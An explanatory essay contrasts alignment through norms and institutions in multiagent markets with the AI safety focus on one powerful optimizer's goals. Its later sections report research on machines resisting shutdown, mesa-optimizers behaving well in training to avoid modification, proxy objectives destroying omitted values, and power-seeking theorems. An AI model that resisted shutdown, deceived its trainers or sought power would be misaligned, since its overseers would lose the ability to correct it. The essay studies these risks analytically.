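# AI Alignment in Societies of Agents and in Single Powerful Systems

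## What are the two views of AI alignment, and where do they come from?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want and value. Two groups of researchers apply the phrase to different things. In AI safety, it usually applies to the objectives of one capable system, and the worry is that these will differ from human goals. This is the single-optimizer view. Researchers on normative multiagent systems, a branch of computer science that studies how rules coordinate many programs and people, apply the phrase to the norms and institutions under which many agents interact. This is the normative multiagent view.

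### A market with artificial buyers and sellers

Suppose a restaurant owner uses a program to buy two boxes of hake every morning at an online fish market. The program is an agent, meaning that it observes its surroundings, such as the boxes on offer and their prices, and acts on them by bidding. The owner is its principal, the person it acts for. Its objective is whatever its builders set it to achieve, such as buying two boxes of hake at the lowest price. If it searches through the possible bids and picks the ones that score highest on that objective, it is an optimizer. Fishing crews have their own agents, which sell their catch.

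The market also has norms, which are rules that permit, forbid or require an action, often with a reward or penalty attached. An example is "pay within a day or lose your deposit." An institution is a lasting set of norms together with the roles and procedures that apply, enforce and change them. In this market, it includes the auctioneer, the credit check and the process for revising fees. People and artificial agents who interact under shared norms make up a mixed society.

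Markets like this exist. Pablo Noriega, in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, described the fish auction in Blanes, a Catalan port, where an auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer shouts "mine". He and his colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona turned the procedure into software, first as Fishmarket and then as MASFIT, which connected several real auctions. In MASFIT, a remote buyer could send software agents to bid in several ports at once against people in the halls. The agents could share a buying plan and report to one another.

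In such a market, we can ask whether an agent pursues what its principal wants and whether the rules lead to outcomes people value. The builders of Fishmarket found that the first does not guarantee the second. Two software agents may both serve their buyers well but make the same bid for the same box, and the auction then deadlocks unless it has a rule for breaking ties. Conversely, rules can protect the outcome when a buyer is careless or dishonest. A traditional auction house checks that a buyer has enough credit before letting him bid, so the crew still gets its money.

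The table shows the four cases these two rules produce. The agent in the lower row is hypothetical. Its builder gave it the objective "win the box" but forgot to mention the budget.

| | Norms aligned | Norms not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents aligned** | Two agents bid the same sum for a box, each within its owner's budget. A tie-break rule gives it to one of them, and the other bids on the next box. | The same two agents bid the same sum, and the auction has no tie-break rule. The sale deadlocks and the fish spoils. |
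| **Agents not aligned** | An agent bids more than its owner can pay. The auction house checks credit first and rejects the bid. | The same agent bids in a market with no credit check. It wins, the owner cannot pay, and the crew goes home without its money. |

The credit check protects the crew and the other buyers. It does little for the owner of the careless agent, who may still find that it has spent all her credit on fish she did not need. A good norm can limit what an agent does to others without making it serve its principal any better. The market also belongs in the lower left cell only if the agent cannot alter the credit records. If an agent could forge its own credit line, the market would move to the lower right cell, even though its rules had not changed.

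### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, is a small model of how faithful agents can arrive at a poor result. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the fish market, cooperating could mean that the seller's agent ships the grade it promised and the buyer's agent pays the full price. Defecting would mean shipping worse fish or holding back part of the payment. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

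| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in either case, so an agent that maximises its own principal's gain will defect when the two play once. The same holds for B. Both principals end up with 3 when they could have had 6, even though each agent was loyal to its principal.

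One repair is for the market to fine every defection by 4. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 5, while cooperating brings 6, and defecting against a defector brings −1, while cooperating brings 0. Any fine above 3 would make cooperating the better choice in both cases, without changing the agents' objectives. Another repair is to change those objectives and keep the game as it is. If each agent counted the other principal's gain as equal to its own principal's, it would score 12 for mutual cooperation, 9 when exactly one side defects and 6 for mutual defection, so it would cooperate without any fine.

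The normative multiagent view suggests remedies like the fine, and the single-optimizer view suggests remedies like the new objective. Both have drawbacks. A fine requires someone outside the players' control to detect the cheating and collect the money. The new objective makes each agent less loyal to the person who deployed it, and a selfish newcomer can exploit such an agent, taking 9 and leaving it with 0.

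### From traffic laws to value alignment

The normative line of work goes back at least to the early 1990s and the problem of coordinating mobile robots. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Having one person program all the robots was unrealistic, and the work would have had to be redone whenever a robot joined or left. Without any shared rules, the robots would have to negotiate or appeal to a central controller at every near-collision. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, such as "keep to the right of the path", as a compromise. Each programmer gives up some plans, such as driving on the left, and in return can count on how everyone else's robots will behave.

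Shoham and Tennenholtz worked this out for robots moving on a square grid. A very strict law sends every robot along one fixed snaking route through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but on a ten-by-ten grid a robot may need 99 moves to reach an adjacent square. A looser law, for robots that can see one square around them, sets up one-way lanes with first-come, first-served junctions and lets robots plan routes close to the shortest ones. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that the general problem of finding a good law automatically is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

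All of this assumed that the robots obey the laws. When different designers build the agents, it may be irrational for some of them to follow a given law, such as "always cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz (1998) himself pointed out that the theory had neglected this.

The Barcelona group's electronic institutions, modeled on the fish market, started from a weaker assumption. As Noriega described it, the framework requires that participants can communicate but assumes nothing about their rationality, capabilities or intentions. It constrains them by controlling the channel they communicate through. Participants act only by sending messages, and a message has an effect only if the institution's conventions allow it. In the fish market, for example, a buyer can only take the box or stay silent while the price is falling. *Electronics Institutions* (Sierra, 2004) presented the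 idea as a natural extension of human institutions to autonomous agents.

The phrase "value alignment" came from outside this group. Sierra and colleagues adopted the view, which they traced to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, that autonomous systems should provably comply with human values. They reasoned that because norms govern behaviour, the norms should be aligned with values, rather than the systems themselves. They proposed a numerical "degree of alignment" to measure how far a norm moves the world towards states preferred under a given value. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza acknowledged taking their definition of the problem from Russell and relaxed his "provably" to "objectively", so that an observable measure of alignment would be enough.

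### From basic drives to beneficial machines

Russell drew on quite different sources. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be dangerous, because a sufficiently advanced system of almost any design will tend to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, resist being harmed and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added further arguments in a 2014 book. Later writers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means.

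Russell brought the worry into mainstream computer science. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced at length, he set aside machine consciousness and asked what happens when a very good decision-maker has a slightly wrong objective. If the outcome depends on many variables and the objective includes only some of them, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. An agent told to buy hake at the lowest price per kilo will ignore freshness, and may well buy the oldest hake in the market. With a more capable system, the neglected variable could be much more important. Russell concluded that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence.

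Russell's 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* proposes three principles for designing an aligned machine. Its only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them from the choices people make. The uncertainty matters most because it affects whether the machine lets people switch it off. If a machine is certain that its objective is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If it is uncertain what people want, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person who reaches for it is probably preventing a mistake.

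In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found that such papers began to appear in earnest around 2015. Some of the papers define value alignment in terms of coordinating objective functions. Another definition concerns preferences among norms, and it seemed to the reviewers far removed from the rest. Several papers give no definition. The search ended in November 2023 and the final screening excluded work centred on AI governance, so the review probably understates how much people have written about rules.

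### Where the two views part

The two views share the term "alignment" and a concern that artificial agents should serve human values. They differ on what has to be aligned, with what, and who can change it.

Russell aims to align the machine's purpose, whereas Noriega and Plaza, in the setting closest to the fish market, aim to align the online system as a whole. They assume that the system can neither observe nor control how its participants make decisions, and they treat aligning individual agents as a separate problem. A market can therefore be aligned in their sense while containing agents that Russell would call misaligned. This case is the lower left cell of the table.

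The two views also differ in what they mean by values. Russell's machine serves "human values", which nobody has written down and which it must infer from people's choices. Sierra and colleagues treat a value as a particular agent's preference between states of the world, whether that agent is human or software. The same rule can then be aligned for one participant and misaligned for another, so somebody has to decide how to combine their preferences. Noriega and Plaza leave that decision to the stakeholders (owners, builders and users) and assume they can reach a consensus. That is a strong assumption in a market where the owner's income comes from commissions that the users pay.

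Russell wants a person to be able to correct the machine or switch it off, and he doubts that rules imposed from outside can constrain a system much more intelligent than the people who wrote them. He compared writing such rules to writing tax law without loopholes for superintelligent tax evaders. Researchers in the normative tradition are used to rules being revised, and some would let the agents help revise them. In *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) want human and artificial participants to jointly control how their shared online spaces develop.

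Actual platforms are far from that. Noriega and colleagues discuss the online game *League of Legends*, whose owner dealt with abusive players first through juries of other players, then through automated penalties, and later through honours that teammates award one another. Critics objected that, throughout these changes, the company alone decided what counted as breaking the rules.

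## How is alignment defined and measured for a society of agents?

A market owner who wants rules that serve a value, such as equality among the fishing crews, needs a way to compare how well different sets of rules serve it. Sierra and colleagues proposed the degree of alignment, which gives each norm a score between −1 and 1. They take a consequentialist view of values, judging actions by their outcomes, so a rule is good by the standard of a value if it leads to states that are good by that standard.

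### States, values and norms

The model starts with a set of states, a set of actions and a set of transitions. A state describes everything relevant at one moment. In the fish market, it could list who owns each box of hake and how much credit each buyer has left. A transition is a step from one state to another through an action. If a buyer takes a box at 40 euros, in the next state she owns the box and has 40 euros less credit. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended, such as a morning's sales.

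The model represents a value as a function, Prf(s, s′), which gives a number from −1 to 1 for how much a given agent prefers state s′ to state s. For an agent who values equal pay, for example, the number is positive if women earn less than men in s and the same as men in s′. A score of 0 means the agent finds the two states equally good.

Since each agent has its own preferences, a group needs a way to combine them. If everyone takes plain averages, it makes no difference whether the group averages over people or over values first. With other methods, the order can matter. Suppose a market introduces identity checks. Ana scores the change 1 for security and −1 for privacy, while Bruno scores it −1 for security and 1 for privacy. If each of them averages their own two scores and the group then takes the lower average, the checks score 0. If the group takes the lower score on each value first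 and then averages, the checks score −1.

In the model, adding a norm changes the transitions between states. In Sierra and colleagues' salary example, being paid without taxes takes a worker from having x to having x plus her salary. With a 20% income tax, the same action takes her to x plus 80% of her salary, a state that may not have existed without the tax.

The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average preference score over all the transitions on all the paths that are possible under the norm:

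Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path) ÷ (total number of transitions)

A positive result means that steps under the norm lead, on average, to states that the agent prefers. There are usually too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues recommend randomly sampling x paths with l transitions each and dividing the sum by x times l. To compare two norms, they subtract one score from the other.

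The score measures change, so a market gets 0 if the crews are equally well off and remain so, or if one crew owns everything and continues to. The degree of alignment can therefore help someone choose between two rules for the same market, but it doesn't measure how good the market is.

### The taxed prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues tried this out on a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 6 and a lone defector earns 9. The state (x, y) is each player's total gain so far. One of their definitions of equality uses the gap between the players as a share of the richer player's total, |x − y| / max(x, y). The preference score for a step is this relative gap before the step minus its value after, so a step that widens the relative gap gets a negative score.

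They compared three norms. One has no tax, and another takes a third of every gain. The "incremental" tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9.

Suppose both players have 6, so the gap is 0. If A then cooperates and B defects, A gains nothing and B gains 9 before tax.

| Norm | B keeps | New state | Gap | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
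| No tax | 9 | (6, 15) | 9/15 | −0.6 |
| One-third tax | 6 | (6, 12) | 6/12 | −0.5 |
| Incremental tax | 4 | (6, 10) | 4/10 | −0.4 |

The incremental tax does best because it takes the most from the defector.

The one-third tax looks better in this single step than it does over a whole game. If the players had been paying it from the start, one round of mutual cooperation would have left them with 4 each instead of 6, and the next step would have taken them to (4, 10). The gap is then 6/10, the same as without a tax, because the tax shrinks every gain in the same proportion. Consistent with this, Sierra and colleagues ranked the one-third tax equal to no tax after sampling 20,000 ten-round games for each case. The incremental tax ranked first whenever one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. When both chose at random, the three norms tied.

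In all of these simulations, at least one player picked moves at random and neither had a strategy, so the scores leave out how agents would respond to the norm. Here are the payoffs after the incremental tax:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player who wants the highest gain will still defect, because defecting brings 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather than 0 if the other player defects. The tax also removes the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, since each player now gets 3 in both cases.

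If both players defect in every round, their gains are always equal, so the equality score is 0 under all three norms and the incremental tax loses its advantage. A fine of 4 for every defection would solve the dilemma by making cooperation the better choice. But if one player defects alone from (6, 6) and pays this fine, that player ends up with 11. The gap is 5/11, so the step scores about −0.45, which is worse than its equality score under the incremental tax.

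Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the players' strategies but set the question aside. A year later, Montes and Sierra (2020) took it up in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, using the same game without the taxes. They define an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no agent can raise its own alignment score by changing its strategy alone. They first considered players who cooperate with some fixed probability. When both players score outcomes by personal gain, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. The equilibrium is the same when one player cares about gain and the other about equality, because the second player can keep outcomes equal only by defecting too. When both care about equality, any pair of matching probabilities is an equilibrium, including one in which nobody ever cooperates. Montes and Sierra left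 the effect of taxes and fines on these equilibria to future work.

### Four meanings of equality

Sierra and colleagues give four definitions of equality, since people mean different things by the word. The table applies each definition to two steps from (6, 6), as player A would score them without a tax.

| What A means by "equality" | A defects, B cooperates: (15, 6) | Both cooperate: (12, 12) |
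|---|---|---|
| Smaller gaps are better | −0.6 | 0 |
| Smaller gaps are better if A's own gain is not lower | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Higher gains for A are better if equality is not lower | 0.3 | 0 |
| Higher gains for A are better, whatever happens to equality | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The definition in the last row has little to do with equality in the ordinary sense. In the simulations, an agent that used it always ranked "no tax" first or tied for first. In the row above it, the formula doesn't match its description. When player A takes advantage of B, the outcome becomes much less equal, yet the step scores 0.3, higher than mutual cooperation, because the formula subtracts B's relative growth from A's and so rewards A for getting ahead. More generally, a score measures alignment with a value only as well as the formula captures that value.

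### A society that collects taxes

The difficulty gets worse when a program searches for norms that score well. Montes and Sierra (2022) built such a program in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. They simulate a society of 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the society pays it all out. Ten agents always try to evade the tax.

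The program chooses twelve numbers to set the norms. Five are tax rates, one for each fifth of the population by wealth, and five are each fifth's share of the payout. The other two are the chance of catching an evader in a given round and the fine a caught evader pays on top of the tax. The chance of catching an evader cannot exceed one half, to reflect the difficulty of enforcing tax law.

Montes and Sierra score the society's state after ten rounds. The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. Fairness here means punishing evaders. Its score is twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1, so it is 1 if all of them do and −1 if none do. A combined score multiplies the two, with a correction so that two negative scores do not make a positive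 one.

For some preferences, scoring only the last state gives the same ranking as averaging over a path. In the taxed dilemma, the equality score of each step is the gap before it minus the gap after it, so when we add up the steps, the gaps in between cancel and only the first and last remain. Scoring the state itself also gives credit to a society that starts out well and stays that way.

The search uses a genetic algorithm that keeps 100 candidate sets of norms, scores each one on 500 simulated runs, and combines the better ones to make new candidates. Montes and Sierra call the winners optimal, but the search stops once a candidate scores above 0.9, so the best scores for equality and fairness have not been proven to be the highest possible. The table shows each winner's three scores, and its first row is the society without taxes or payouts.

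| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (society left as it started) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Highest possible minimum of equality and fairness | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms chosen for equality scored 0.95, yet in the run that Montes and Sierra plotted, most of the evaders became the richest agents in the society. This can happen because the equality score depends only on how wealth is spread over the whole population. For example, the score would still be 0.95 if 195 agents held the same amount and five held twice as much, even if all five were evaders. The fairness score of −0.28 means that, on average, only about 36% of the evaders finished in the poorest fifth.

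Montes and Sierra also calculated how much each norm contributed, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages how much the score rises when a norm is added to each possible combination of the others. The equality score was 0.61 higher than in the untouched society. The tax rates accounted for 0.50 of this, the chance of catching evaders for 0.07 and the fine for 0.01. Punishing evaders more harshly would therefore have raised the score very little.

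The norms chosen for fairness have their own flaw, which is that they impoverish many law-abiding agents, as Montes and Sierra note. In every round, they take 72% and 66% of the wealth of the two richest fifths and only 1% from the poorest. But they give the poorest fifth only 2% of the payout, while the middle fifth gets 42%. Montes and Sierra explain that this keeps evaders poor once they have fallen to the bottom. Each fifth contains 40 agents and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 law-abiding agents are always in the poorest fifth. The fairness formula doesn't count these law-abiding agents.

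The search program is an optimizer, so Russell's warning about neglected variables applies to it. The equality formula includes the distribution of wealth but omits who cheated, and the search found norms that do well on the first and badly on the second. Moving alignment from the agents to the norms therefore only shifts the problem of a slightly wrong objective to whoever chooses the norms.

Combining the values helped in this case. The norms chosen for the combined score did almost as well on fairness as the norms chosen for fairness alone, and better on equality. Montes and Sierra want designers to use such comparisons to revise their formulas and run the search again. This works if the designer has thought of the missing value and can write a formula for it. For example, nobody would have found the rich evaders if the table had not included fairness.

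### Why the norms and not the agents?

Montes and Sierra treat alignment as a property of norms because building values into each agent's reasoning, as other researchers do, requires complete access to the agent's inner workings. A platform's host lacks that access when other people have built the participants. The operator of a fish auction, for example, cannot inspect the bidding software of a buyer in another port.

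In a keynote talk, *Machines that now what matters*, Sierra (2025) put this more generally. He argued that no one can guarantee how an individual fully autonomous system will behave, but people can design communities in which unacceptable behaviour leads to repairs and punishment and incentives encourage desirable behaviour. His model was the farming communities of the Horta in Valencia, where 84 irrigators approved formal rules for sharing water in 1435. Farmers there take water in turns, which makes monitoring easy, and Sierra put the frequency of sanctions at only 0.8%. The comparison is limited because the right to water in the Horta comes with the land, so a farmer who cheats can't easily leave and start again elsewhere, whereas a software agent may be able to return to a market under another name.

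Since the host lacks this access but can change the norms, it makes sense to work on norms. How much this achieves depends on how much of the participants' behaviour passes through the host's system. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, therefore restrict the problem to systems that all of the participants' behaviour passes through. They define an online institution as a system that people and software agents can enter and leave, and where they interact only through an interface that enforces the rules. They count Uber and Amazon as examples.

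Noriega and colleagues describe an online institution in three parts. The first is the relevant piece of the real world, such as the hake and the buyers' money in a fish auction. The second is an abstract description of that piece together with the rules, such as "no bid may exceed the buyer's credit." The third is the technology that runs the institution, such as the software that checks each bid. The three parts must agree, so a buyer who wins a box of hake must own it in the hall, under the rules and in the database. The institution also needs what they call integrity, which means that it admits only approved participants, its interfaces work correctly, its data cannot be corrupted, and no information enters or leaves without permission. It must also be compatible with its surroundings, including the law, technical standards and the habits of the people who use it.

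This structure makes it possible to compute an alignment score for a working market. At any moment the institution has a single state, which is the same for every participant and consists of a finite number of observable facts. Noriega and colleagues propose breaking a value down into goals, each with a function that scores the state and a minimum acceptable score. For example, if the market values fair treatment of crews, one goal could be to pay crews within a day. The function could be the share of crews paid on time, with a minimum of 95%.

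The designers can then try to meet the goals by adding or removing actions, changing the norms or giving participants different information. Noriega and colleagues would judge the result by whether it meets the goals, what side effects it has, and whether each group of stakeholders finds it acceptable by its own standards. They add that an institution may run its own software agents, such as an automated auctioneer, and that its builders can engineer those agents' values directly.

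### What the measure assumes

A degree of alignment depends on several assumptions about the society:

- **Only admissible actions change the world.** Sierra and colleagues assume that the state changes only through recognised events and through actions that comply with the rules. A bid above a buyer's credit simply has no effect.
- **There is one state, and someone can observe it.** A score for equality requires knowing what everyone has.
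- **Agents do not respond to the norms.** The players in the taxed dilemma had no strategies. In the tax society, 190 agents always pay and ten always try to evade, however large the fine. The fine can move money but cannot deter anyone.
- **Enforcement works as the norms describe.** Montes and Sierra write that they assume regimentation in the tax society, which means making forbidden actions impossible. The term fits their example poorly, because the evaders do evade and the winning norms catch them only 31% to 45% of the time. What the simulation does guarantee is that every evader who gets caught pays and that the payout follows the rules.
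- **The designer fixes what each value means.** Montes and Sierra regard this as an advantage, because it gives the designer complete control over the meaning.
- **Every transition is equally likely.** Sierra and colleagues adopt this for simplicity and say that it is untrue in reality.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the degree of alignment for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It assumes that all paths are equally likely, an assumption Montes and Sierra had already dropped in the tax society, where common outcomes count for more in the average because they occur in more of the simulated runs. In Barez and Torr's example, a self-driving car can follow the rule "always drive slow" or the rule "drive fast when safe." The slow rule scores 0 for safety because the car starts safe and stays safe. The fast rule scores about −0.22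 because some paths end in an accident. Barez and Torr give probabilities for some of the car's moves, such as 0.6 for an accident when it drives fast in an unsafe state, but do not use them to weight the paths. They list this kind of simplification among the limits of their work and add that no one had yet tested the formalism empirically.

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, extended the tax society to groups with different values. The government values equality, the middle fifth wants evaders punished and the richest fifth wants as large a share of the wealth as possible. Their program produces a range of solutions with different trade-offs, and decision-makers have to pick one. In the solution that best serves the richest fifth, that group holds 99.9% of all wealth and the equality score is −0.60, while in the most equal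 solution it holds 20%. Their fairness results are harder to interpret because they report scores of up to 7 on a formula that, as they describe it, should not exceed 1. They still assume that all the values are known in advance and do not change.

Osman and d'Inverno's *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024) allows the meaning of a value to change. It represents a value as a branching diagram, with an abstract concept such as fairness at the top and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. For example, on uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help, a community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer it. This made no sense in a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help without volunteering, so fairness there came to mean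 dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

This framework can define balanced give and take in two ways. One compares how often a member asks for help with how often she offers it, and the other with how often she is chosen to help. Suppose a woman offers help ten times, is chosen twice and asks for help four times. She is fair by the first measure but greedy by the second. Osman and d'Inverno also allow properties that concern actions themselves, such as "lying is never acceptable", which relaxes the purely consequentialist view of values.

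So the designer no longer has to decide alone and permanently what a value means. But in his 2025 keynote, Sierra still left it to the human designer to decide how to ground a value.

Assumptions about behaviour have changed less in these works. In the society that Riad and colleagues simulate, evaders still evade whatever the fine. Noriega and colleagues define an online institution partly by which actions are admissible. Their model therefore does not cover an agent that finds a way to alter the credit records directly, and the score of the market's norms stays the same however much hake that agent takes.

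## Why does AI safety focus on the goals of one powerful system?

An agent that can alter the market's credit records is beyond the reach of the market's rules, so what it does next depends on its goals. The single-optimizer view starts from cases like this. Its argument has four steps:

- People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective they give a machine will leave something out.
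- Even if the objective is right, training may leave the machine with a different goal.
- Whatever its goal, a capable machine will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.
- If the machine is capable enough, it can get the resources and prevent the shutdown, even if people object and rules forbid it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's longer version of the argument. Carlsmith adds that building such machines will become feasible by 2070 and that there will be strong incentives to do so. His version ends with humanity permanently losing power. One such machine is enough for the argument, however well the others behave, so the single-optimizer view concentrates on the goals of one system. Whether one system could get that far ahead of its rivals is a separate question.

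### What an objective leaves out

Unlike an employee, whose own interests may conflict with her employer's, a program has no interests until someone gives it an objective. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) traces the conflict between people and programs to the impossibility of specifying an objective completely and correctly.

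In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed the harm an incomplete objective can cause. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that a person cares about, and she prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point she can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. She has to act through a robot, which pursues a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes.

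Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

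The table shows one path the system could take, assuming that the site starts with high diversity and well-being and that no attribute can fall below 0.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

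At first, raising the proxy also raises the total value, because the site has plenty of diversity and little revenue. The total value peaks at 20 and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. In the last step, the system gives up the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a better score, so it would not have settled.

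Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually makes the person worse off, whichever attributes she put in the proxy. The further that attribute can fall, the worse off she ends up, without limit.

A norm can set a minimum standard for something an agent's goals leave out. If the fish market bans the sale of spoiled hake, an agent that ignores freshness will at worst buy hake that is barely fresh enough to sell legally. But a norm protects only the attributes that the rule-makers thought of, and only if the agent cannot evade it.

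Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute the proxy omits, which is hard to build because nobody has a full list of those attributes. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy. In the example above, the designers should change the proxy or stop the system when all four attributes reach 5. Updating works only if the robot gives up omitted attributes solely in exchange for gains in the proxy, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective.

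### When training produces a different goal

Training adjusts a program until it scores well on an objective, but a program can score well for the wrong reason. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. The objective of getting the coin was correct, but the agents had learned to go right, which had earned the same score during training.

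This is called goal misgeneralisation. It is one form of inner misalignment, in which the goal a system learns differs from the objective its designers trained it on. In another example, agents trained in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys, although half were useless.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained program that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. Pierucci and colleagues give several reasons to expect training to produce one. Training favours compact programs, and a short program that searches for good actions can handle more situations than a long list of stored responses. This advantage grows as tasks become more varied and need more planning. A mesa-optimizer whose objective extends beyond training would also have a reason to score well on the training objective, to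 avoid being changed. Its good behaviour during training would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

Thorstad accepts that goals misgeneralise to some degree, but he doubts that the errors will be nearly large enough to cause a catastrophe. Many examples of misgeneralisation involve very simple systems, and he expects a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge to make fewer such mistakes. Pierucci and colleagues describe one made by the language model Gopher in a test where it had to evaluate expressions and could ask for missing values. It asked redundant questions even when no values were missing. This is goal misgeneralisation, but it is much milder than the kind that would lead to a catastrophe.

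### A theorem about power

Omohundro argued informally that machines with very different goals would acquire resources and resist shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

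Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

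Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Turner and colleagues' main example is a small world in which the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can stay forever in four states: the off state, one state in the left room and two in the right room. They proved that if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, then in at least half of the shuffles, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown.

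Turner and Tadepalli raised the share of reward functions for which staying on is best to at least three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), because the highest of the four rewards is no more likely to land on the off state than on any of the other three. The share can be much higher in a world with more states the agent can stay in. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

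Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only optimal policies in finite worlds, while trained policies are rarely optimal in complex ones. They also point out that real reward functions are not random, because designers usually try to specify a good reward. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### What the theorem leaves open

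Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires or give it more options later. He found no leaning towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, which are the other items on Bostrom's list of means that are useful for most goals. The leanings he did find are weak. They mean only that an agent with n possible actions picks the favoured one with a probability above 1/n, and that probability could still be low.

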